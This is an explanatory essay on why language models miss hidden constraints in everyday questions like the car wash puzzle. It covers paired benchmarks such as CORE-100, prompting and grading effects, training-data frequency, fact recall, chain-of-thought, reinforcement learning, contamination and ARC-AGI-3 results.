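GPT-OSS-120B's success shows a problem with ordinary scoring. A model that always recommended driving would get the car wash question right every time without taking the car into account. The mistake would appear only on a question where walking is better, such as how to get to the same car wash to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called CORE-100 from such pairs. It has 100 everyday situations, each with a choice between a cautious action, such as driving, and an easier one. Each situation has two versions, one with a hidden constraint that the cautious action satisfies and one without it. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a person can carry a lamp but not a couch. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average, so a model can't easily tell them apart except by the relevant fact.

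The scoring uses two proportions:

- p_A is how often a test-taker chooses the cautious action when the constraint applies, where that action is right.
- p_R is how often the test-taker chooses the same action when the constraint is absent, where it is wrong.

Selectivity is the difference between them, S = p_A − p_R. A perfect test-taker has S = 1 − 0 = 1, and one that always recommends driving has S = 1 − 1 = 0. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on the two versions:

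(p_A + (1 − p_R))/2 = (1 + S)/2.

Always driving therefore gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so its p_A was 1.00, but it chose the cautious action 18% of the time when no constraint applied. Its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy was (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91. GPT-5.4 had a selectivity of 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of 0.805. The human raters had a selectivity of 0.96 − 0.10 = 0.86 and a balanced accuracy of 0.93. The table gives the published values of S, which differ slightly from these because of rounding.

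| Test-taker | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| *Human raters* | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

The researchers tested ten models in July 2026, asking each question seven times. Nine were less selective than the raters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective. The margins of error for V4 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 include the raters' score, so these four were about level with the raters. The other six were reliably less selective.

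All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed one that was present. Ordinary accuracy counts only the questions with a constraint, so it overstated how well every model did. Switching to balanced accuracy also changed the ranking, moving Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second.

The car wash question on its own has the same weakness as ordinary accuracy. Some of the models that passed Opper's test, and some of the 10,000 people, may simply have favored driving. The test did not include a question about a gift card, which could have revealed this preference.

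### Why the raters' score is optimistic

The human score in CORE-100 comes from the same ratings that decided which questions went into the test. The researchers started with 141 situations, and five raters judged each version of each one. The researchers kept a situation only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the better action in both versions. This rule alone guarantees that the raters' p_A is at least 0.8 and their p_R at most 0.2, so their selectivity could not be below 0.6.

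The official answer is whichever one most of the five raters chose, so a rater is wrong only when they disagree with the majority. If all five overlooked the same thing, they would be scored as right and a more careful model as wrong. The models had no influence on the official answers.

The raters were also more attentive than most people. They were 22 trained annotators who earned $35 an hour, while Rapidata's participants tapped one of two buttons in an app. Some raters saw a revised version of a situation they had already judged, which may have helped them. The raters could also answer "both", "depends" or "neither", while the models had to choose one of the two actions.

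A fair comparison would use new raters who had no part in choosing the questions, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Those raters would probably score below 0.867, and ordinary app users might score much lower. The four best models of July 2026 may therefore have been at least as selective as most people, but no published test has given new people both versions of these questions.

Selecting clear questions, however, answers the complaint about ambiguity. The researchers dropped situations with debatable answers, such as whether household bleach is suitable for a swimming pool. When models failed one of the remaining questions, at least four out of five raters had found its answer clear.

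### Objects that have to be there

Before CORE-100, the same researchers built a broader test called HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark) and tried it on 14 models. It sorts hidden constraints into five kinds. Models miss a constraint mainly when it requires an object to be present, as in the car wash question.

| Kind of constraint | Example | HOB accuracy (%) | CORE-100: cautious action when the constraint applies (%) | CORE-100: cautious action when it doesn't (%) |
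|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5 | 72.9 | 18.8 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0 | 92.3 | 20.6 |
| Validity | A car shouldn't drive on a flat tire | 93.3 | 99.5 | 21.5 |
| Scope | A gas station doesn't repair tires | 83.9 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| Procedure | The store is closed | 81.7 | 99.7 | 28.0 |

The HOB column covers only questions in which a constraint applies. Presence was the hardest kind of constraint for 12 of the 14 models. Models also did better when the misleading cue was weaker, as the distance experiment would predict. On 19 situations written in three versions, accuracy was 70.0% with a strong cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

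Models almost never missed constraints of validity, scope or procedure in CORE-100, although they had made many such errors on HOB. The two tests used different models and formats, but some of the HOB errors probably came from debatable questions that the raters later removed. Models still missed presence constraints after the raters removed those questions, so unclear wording is a poor explanation for these errors.

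The weakness varied a lot between models. In CORE-100, when the constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all or nearly all of the presence questions right, while GPT-5.4 chose the right action 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the other kinds of constraint. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, and the average model chose driving only 46% of the time. Only 16 of the 100 situations involve presence, so each model's percentage is rough, but the 25-point gap between presence and the other kinds is far too large to be chance.

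### Whether models know the constraint

Models that give the wrong answer have usually learned that a car wash needs a car. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in Jo's test, Jo asked how the car would get washed, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question reveals the answer, so these corrections show only that the model can use the fact once someone points it out.

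Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked for the same gap using 1,145 questions about impossible tasks, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters underwater or carrying water in a slotted spoon. The questions include numbers that suggest a calculation. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 avoided it 45.5% of the time. Some models mentioned the problem and then did the task anyway. When asked about the relevant fact without the misleading task, they often answered correctly.

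These percentages don't describe how often models fail in daily use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those that were too easy for it. The researchers also give no human score. People would surely notice that a lighter won't work underwater, but they might overlook some of the subtler traps in a long question full of numbers.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) trained a simple program to tell from a model's internal numbers whether a question contained the constraint. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, both open-weight models. But the program may have picked up differences in wording between the two versions of a question, so this is weak evidence that the models had worked out what the constraint meant.

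The researchers therefore tried to change the answers. They gave the model a question that states the constraint, copied the model's internal numbers at one layer, and inserted them while it read the original question, where the constraint is hidden. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 on average and made little difference when no constraint applied, so information about the constraint can evidently change that model's decision when it is present in the right form. The method had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. The reason is less clear, since the researchers changed only one layer and the relevant information could be elsewhere.

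### What prompting fixes

If a model knows the constraint but doesn't use it, better instructions might help. Jo tested several on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each, with the car wash 100 meters away. When told that it was an expert adviser, the model was still wrong every time. When told to work through the Situation, Task, Action and Result, a format that job applicants use to prepare for interviews, it was right 17 times out of 20.

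The difference seems to arise when the model writes down the task. In all 17 right answers, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, the description centered on the person.

The instructions lost their effect inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 tries when it received the four-step format alone. The same format was then placed within the instructions for InterviewMate, an interview-coaching program that Jo works on. Those instructions are more than 60 lines long and include the advice to "lead with specifics". The model was then right in none of 20 tries with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. One answer recommended walking and only afterward explained correctly that the car had to be there, so the reasoning came too late to change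 the recommendation.

Jo didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the bare question in the follow-up, so it is unclear how much of the model's perfect score came from the format and how much from its being newer. Both studies also used only a question where driving is right, which is the weakness that paired questions were meant to fix. A prompt that made the model always recommend driving would have scored 100%.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts on pairs with four models. The prompts told the models to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, only telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps reliably raised selectivity, by 0.041. Selectivity fell slightly in six of the others.

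Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised the share of HOB questions it got right on all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%, but that gain overstates how much the prompt helps. On CORE-100, the same prompt raised the model's score on questions with a constraint by only 0.4 points. The constraints GPT-5.4 missed were all about presence, so the prompt did almost nothing for questions like the car wash. The prompt also made the model apply constraints that weren't there about 5 points more often.

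Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable did more harm, reducing its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. The model handled the questions with constraints as well as before but chose the cautious action much more often when there was no reason to.

Stating the constraint in the question helps models that would otherwise miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's score by 16 points more, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 points more, than adding an irrelevant clause about the couch's cover. But to add such a clause, the user must first notice the constraint, which is the hard part of the problem.

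Grading can also distort the results. In one check, GPT-5.4 graded answers to CORE-100 questions whose right answers were already known. When given a description of the constraint with each question, it marked 95 of 96 right answers to the constraint-free questions as wrong. Without the description, it made no mistakes.

This casts doubt on a result from Li, Krishnan and Padman, who used a single language model as a grader. They report that DeepSeek R1 with thinking switched on got at most 22% of the constraint-free questions right. On CORE-100, where a program read the answers, the same model got 88% right. The questions were different, but a gap that large suggests that much of the apparent harm from thinking came from the grading.

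### Models released after spring 2026

Newer models mostly answer the car wash question correctly. Opper's website lets people put a question to several models at once. In one comparison there, *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 all recommended driving. In another, *I need to wash my car*, which used slightly older models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended driving, while Grok 4.3 recommended walking.

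These polls are much weaker evidence than the original test, because each model answers only once or a few times. GPT-5.5 recommended walking in another Opper poll, although it chose driving elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7 argued for walking in a debate among six models, saying that 50 meters is a short and healthy walk.

The question is also famous now, so a model may answer it correctly from memory. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, said that people could no longer reproduce the failure at home because the models had learned the example. In Jo's two studies, a newer model could do better either because it reasons better or because its training data included discussion of the question.

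New questions with the same structure are a better test, and they gave mixed results in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released before spring, had no trouble with the presence questions in CORE-100, while GPT-5.4 missed more than half of the constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the newest models in the study, applied the constraint in 96% of its answers to the presence questions. There appear to be no published results on the paired questions for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Based on September 2026 SimpleBench scores, such models would probably notice most hidden constraints, but that benchmark has no matching questions to test whether they also apply constraints that aren't there.

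## What training data and reasoning explain

Most models that recommended walking to the car wash knew that a car has to be there to be washed, so ignorance can't explain their mistake. Ignorance is a better explanation for many wrong answers to quiz questions, and researchers can test that explanation when a model's developers have published its pretraining text.

### How often a fact appears in the training text

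Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested several families of open models on trivia questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

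The counts are rough, because only a third of 300 documents that the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Questions about rare facts could also be harder for some other reason. To test this, the researchers deleted all the documents they had matched to a sample of questions, about 30% of a training collection, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. On questions that many documents had covered, it did much worse than a model trained on the whole collection. Both models did badly on questions that few documents had covered. This is strong evidence that repetition causes a model to learn a fact.

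Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by the monthly visits to its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 of their 14,000 questions with the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a much larger GPT-3 model scored 19%. Size helped mainly with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts also rose with size, but very slowly. They estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has, to match people who could read the relevant text.

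Some facts are hard to recall for reasons other than rarity. Luo, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT on questions made from databases of facts. They scored it from 0 to 100, and refusals to answer also lowered the score. ChatGPT got 74.0 on general facts and 49.0 on medical ones, which fits the idea that common facts are easier. But it got only 35.8 on questions about where and when people were born and died, although those facts also came from Wikipedia. Luo and colleagues suspect that such questions are hard because they have so many possible answers.

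Repetition in the training data explains much of the pattern in everyday trivia, where small open models knew roughly twice as much of the history as of the music. It also explains why a search engine helped those models so much, since a search supplies the document that training didn't repeat often enough. It explains less about the question on the pin in *The Hunger Games*, which most of the models got wrong even though the mockingjay is often mentioned online.

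### Facts that models store but fail to recall

No model has come close to 10¹⁸ parameters, yet the strongest models of 2025 stored most of the rare facts on Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tried to separate storing a fact from being able to recall it.

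To test storage, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. A fact counted as stored if most of the model's answers were right on at least one task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked where Oasis played its first gig, in different words, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A fact counted as known only if most answers to each of the four questions were right.

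GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones.

The definitions exaggerate this contrast, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to have stored a fact but all four to know it. If the four results were independent, passing all of them 84.6% and 63.3% of the time would mean passing each one about 96% and 89% of the time, a gap of 7 points rather than 21. Results on the same fact are surely not independent, so the gap for a single question is probably between 7 and 21 points.

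Smaller models lack many facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts tested, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. Everyday trivia tests mostly used models of about that size, and a detail about a French comedian may be much rarer than anything in an English Wikipedia article. Missing facts are therefore still a good explanation for the trivia results, while the strongest models more often fail to recall facts they have stored.

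Failed recall may also explain some of the trouble models had with quizbowl clues. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, but 74% when the question reversed that order. With multiple-choice questions, the models did no worse on the reversed versions. Quizbowl clues offer no options, and they often reverse the order because they usually give a detail and ask for the subject. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly on quizbowl questions.

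### Answers and tasks that are common in text

A model can also know everything it needs and still get the answer wrong because another answer is more common in text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models do better on more common text in tasks where frequency should make no difference. One task was decoding messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The method is the same for every shift, but people write about some shifts far more often than others, and 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in a large collection of web text. GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of the messages correctly with those shifts and less than 3% with any other.

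The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on common and rare versions of several tasks.

| Common version | Right (%) | Rare version | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 1 | 82 | Decode a cipher with a shift of 2 | 2 |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80 | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32 |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76 | Join the second letters of seven words | 3 |

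The formula in the second row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often in text. Sorting provides a check. The web collection mentioned alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentioned ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so it had no general trouble with sorting backward.

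The probability of the answer also affected accuracy. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. Some of its mistakes were fluent sentences unrelated to the message. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

One way to understand this is to multiply two sources of evidence. Suppose the letters in a message favor the right decoding over a wrong one by 4 to 1, but the wrong one is 20 times as common in ordinary text. Together they favor the wrong answer by 5 to 1. If the model decodes more carefully, so that the letters favor the right answer by 1,000 to 1, the total favors the right answer by 50 to 1. This simplified picture doesn't describe what the network calculates, but it predicts that more careful decoding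 should reduce the effect of how common each answer is without removing it.

In a follow-up study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on some of the same tasks. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions, scoring 100% and 99.9% on the two versions of the acronym task. The gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking the model to sort words that all began with the letter i. Accuracy also still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging on the cipher task from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The model wrote longer chains of thought when the answer was unlikely.

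People would probably do better on likely sentences too, since anyone who has decoded half of an ordinary sentence can guess the rest. Rare ciphers are better evidence of a difference between people and models. Someone who can shift letters by three places can also shift them by two, but GPT-4 got 76% on the three-place shift and 2% on the two-place shift.

This explanation fits the altered mathematics problems and famous puzzles well. A model that has seen the original solution many times has strong evidence for the wrong answer, and must read the changed detail carefully enough to outweigh it. The explanation also fits the car wash question. In Li and colleagues' distance experiment, the hidden constraint shifted the models' preference toward driving, but the short distance often had a larger effect in favor of walking. Their score was the logarithm of the odds, so adding to the score multiplies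 the odds.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews many such errors and lists several proposed causes. One is that training to predict the next word favors completing familiar patterns over careful reasoning. Another is that models learn from text alone, while people learn by acting in the physical world. A lack of physical experience may make questions about car washes and melting ice cubes harder to learn to answer, since writers rarely state what everyone knows, but it evidently doesn't make them impossible. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no more physical experience than the models that failed, correctly answered almost all the questions about objects that have to be present.

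### Why calculation needs written steps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it predicts, because the text passes through the same number of layers every time. Recalling the capital of Peru takes a single lookup, however long the question is. The work of adding numbers grows with the length of the list, so adding 40 numbers takes 39 additions. If the model must answer at once, it has to do all the work in one pass through the layers. Each token of a chain of thought gives it another pass, and the written text keeps the intermediate results, as paper does for a person.

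Researchers can study this with problems that grow while staying equally simple. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) covers four such tasks, including adding up n random whole numbers between 0 and 100. It describes the average length of a model's correct answers with a power law, which has the form

length = c × nᵇ,

where c and b are constants fitted to the data. If b is 1, twice as many numbers need twice as many tokens. If b is 2, they need four times as many. No such law should apply to recalling a capital city, since there is no n to increase.

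On at least some tasks, language models seem to work out an answer as they write the steps, rather than choosing it beforehand. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's final answer could be predicted from its internal numbers as it worked. One of the tasks was parity, which means deciding whether a count is odd or even. Predictions made at the start were close to random, and the right answer became clear only one step before the end, when the model had finished counting.

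*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the written steps in solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems also influenced the final answer, but only until about 85% of the way through, usually step 5 of 6. Later text had almost no influence or made the answer worse. This is compatible with the parity result, since the last step of a short solution often just repeats a number the model has already worked out.

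Small errors add up when a model reasons in written steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will get all of 10 steps right about 90% of the time, but all of 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Malek and colleagues, who wrote the unpuzzles, saw a similar decline in 2025 when they made simple tasks longer. In one task, a model had to pick which of four assignments of true and false made a logical formula true. OpenAI's o1 got 100% of the formulas right at the smallest size, 73% at a medium size and 35% at the largest, where guessing would have given 25%.

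Models' need to write out steps explains their early weakness in mathematics better than the other ideas do. GPT-3 could name the order of operations but not follow it, and the ChatGPT models that wrote out their algebra did far better on the bat-and-ball problems. This need also explains why models improved at mathematics so quickly once developers trained them to write long solutions.

Step-by-step reasoning explains performance on trick questions less well. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) compares nine conventional and reasoning models and reports that step-by-step work can help with planning, navigation and spatial problems as well as mathematics. But extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's SimpleBench score by less than two points. Most trick questions need only one or two steps, and a longer calculation doesn't help when the model is calculating the wrong thing.

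### Thinking also helps with single facts

Recall benefits from extra computation, even though it may need no chain of reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with and without thinking, on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. In one of the sets, 90% of the questions asked for a single fact. Thinking raised accuracy for all three models on both sets. It also raised the chance that at least one of 100 answers to the same question was right, nearly doubling it in some cases, so the models could recall some facts that they almost never produced without thinking.

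To learn why, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no thinking, this raised the model's accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase just once helped less, so the gain came partly from the extra passes through the network. On one of the sets, the benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens of this text and then declined.

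The real chains of thought helped more than the meaningless ones because the models wrote down related facts, which made the right answer easier to find. When the researchers switched thinking off and gave the model only a short list of those facts, it kept most of the benefit. But chains of thought that contained false facts were much more likely to end in a false answer.

Calderon and colleagues reached a similar result with different models. Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. Thinking helped most when recall was weakest, with Gemini 3 Pro gaining 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones.

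Given these results, two of the comparisons with people probably understated what models could recall, because neither let a model think before answering. The 2024 quizbowl study allowed only a short answer, and the French trivia test compared the probabilities a model gave to four options. People could think for as long as the game or the question allowed. The models tested weren't reasoning models, though, so they might have gained less from thinking first.

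### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning taught models to use those written steps well. In its simplest form, the training repeats the following loop:

1. A program gives the model a problem whose answer is already known.
2. The model writes several complete solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random.
3. The program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.
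4. It subtracts the group's average from each solution's points.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average solutions become more likely and those in below-average solutions less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two are right. If a right solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each right solution +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes whatever the model did in the two right solutions, such as checking a result or starting again after a dead end, a little more common. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

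This is a simplified version, and OpenAI hasn't published exactly how it trained o1. The company did say that it used reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems with a chain of thought, as McCoy and colleagues note. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) says o1's progress likely came from maximizing rewards and not only from better prediction of text. According to *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1 was particularly strong in mathematics, coding and science when it came out in September 2024, and scored close to full marks on a Dutch school mathematics exam. A program can check many answers in these subjects.

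Mathematics may have improved first because its answers are easy to check, but this is a conjecture. It fits the dates, since models matched teams of mathematicians in 2025 but only reached the human score on SimpleBench in 2026. But o1 differed from earlier models in more than one way, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The gains also extended beyond mathematics, with o1-preview scoring more than twice as high as GPT-4o on SimpleBench.

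The answer to the car wash question is as easy to check as the answer to a mathematics problem, because it is always "drive", but a right answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose a quarter of a model's solutions use sound reasoning and always reach the right answer, while the rest are guesses. On a question with two choices, half the guesses are also right, so only 40% of the rewarded solutions contain sound reasoning. On a mathematics problem where a guess has a 1% chance of being right, 97% do. Rewarding "drive" would also teach a model to recommend driving everywhere, unless the training included matching questions where walking is right.

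Such questions are also expensive to make. A program can write any number of addition problems with their answers, but each version of every situation in CORE-100 needed five human judges. Some developers may have paid for many more such questions, which is one possible explanation for the recent improvement, but the companies haven't published enough about their training to tell.

### Test questions in the training data

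If a model has seen the test in training, that alone can explain a high score. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for this contamination in MMLU, the broad academic exam, using six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B.

Researchers searched the web for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. Of the 513 questions, 13.8% were contaminated. The figure for philosophy was 67%, but that is only six questions out of nine. A model may not have trained on a question that appears on the web, and it may have trained on one that the search missed.

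Reddy and Karmakar estimated that contamination raised the models' accuracy by about 4 points. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it, multiplying the average accuracy (0.74) by the share of contaminated questions (0.138) and by a fixed factor of 0.4 taken from earlier work, which gives 0.041.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions in two ways, once using different words and once describing the main subject without naming it. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. But the results for each MMLU subject imply an average of 66.0% on the same originals, so the drop for indirect questions is either 7 or about 11 points.

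The models also differed a lot. GPT-4o scored 9 points higher on the reworded questions, while Qwen3-235B scored 13.5 points lower. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the originals right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to a special form of memorization, but a fault in the test seems more likely, such as a length limit that cut off the model's chain of thought before its answer. Without DeepSeek-R1, the average drop for indirect questions is about 8 points, so the overall result doesn't depend on that model.

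Rewording a question can make it harder or vaguer for reasons unrelated to memory, as the altered mathematics problems showed. Identifying a subject from an indirect description is an extra step for anyone. Nobody gave the new versions to people, so the drop in scores is an upper estimate of how much the models relied on familiar wording.

The most striking figure, that 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization, is also the weakest. The researchers hid a wrong option or a word of the question and asked the model to fill it in, but a good reader can often guess a missing word from its context. If the visible options are "both statements are true", "both are false" and "only the first is true", nearly anyone could supply the fourth. Running the same test on newly written questions would have shown how often models succeed without having seen the questions before. Reddy and Karmakar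 instead assumed that this rate would be between zero and 5%.

The few points that contamination adds to scores are too few to explain the models' lead over ordinary people on MMLU. Contamination also can't explain good results on questions that weren't public when the models were trained, such as Qwen2.5-14B's results on the *Jeopardy!* clues from 2025. On trick questions, contamination should inflate models' scores, so it can't explain why they did worse than people.

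### Whether models only recite

Some researchers take the failures on altered puzzles as evidence that models mostly repeat what they have memorized. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made longer. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255. Models started to fail at around 8 disks, and they failed at about the same point even when the researchers gave them the procedure.

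Malek and colleagues report that the study included some unsolvable puzzles and may have ignored limits on how much text a model can write. Failure on a long puzzle is also poor evidence that a model is reciting. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would complete a 255-move puzzle without an error only 28% of the time, even if it understood the procedure perfectly. A person who had to write out 255 moves without touching the disks would surely make mistakes too.

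The unpuzzles are better evidence because their solutions are short. They show that a model's memory of a famous puzzle can override the text of a new one. But the best model solved 80% of the versions with unfamiliar wording, so the results don't show that models can only recall.

Games that a model has never seen give a more direct test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to try actions, work out the rules and goal, and then plan a solution. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, on a set of these games that isn't fully public.

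In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The 37-point gap therefore reflects memory during a game more than the ability to discover rules. People remember what they have tried in a game, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison, although the standard one makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

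The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Leaving out those who didn't finish probably makes the baseline better than the typical person's performance. With the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented its own shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned.

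A model that could only recite could not do this. OpenAI may have trained Astra on the public games, which have the same format, but each game has its own rules to discover. The proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026 also suggest that models do more than recite, since no text contained the answers.

ARC Prize itself doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. A player who misunderstands a rule also finds out on the next move, whereas a model that answers a trick question by recommending walking to the car wash gets no such feedback. And a new game has no famous solution to mislead the model, so Astra's score doesn't show whether it would still fall for a familiar puzzle with one detail changed. Testing that would require giving a well-known game with one rule changed to both the newest models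 and people who already know how to play.
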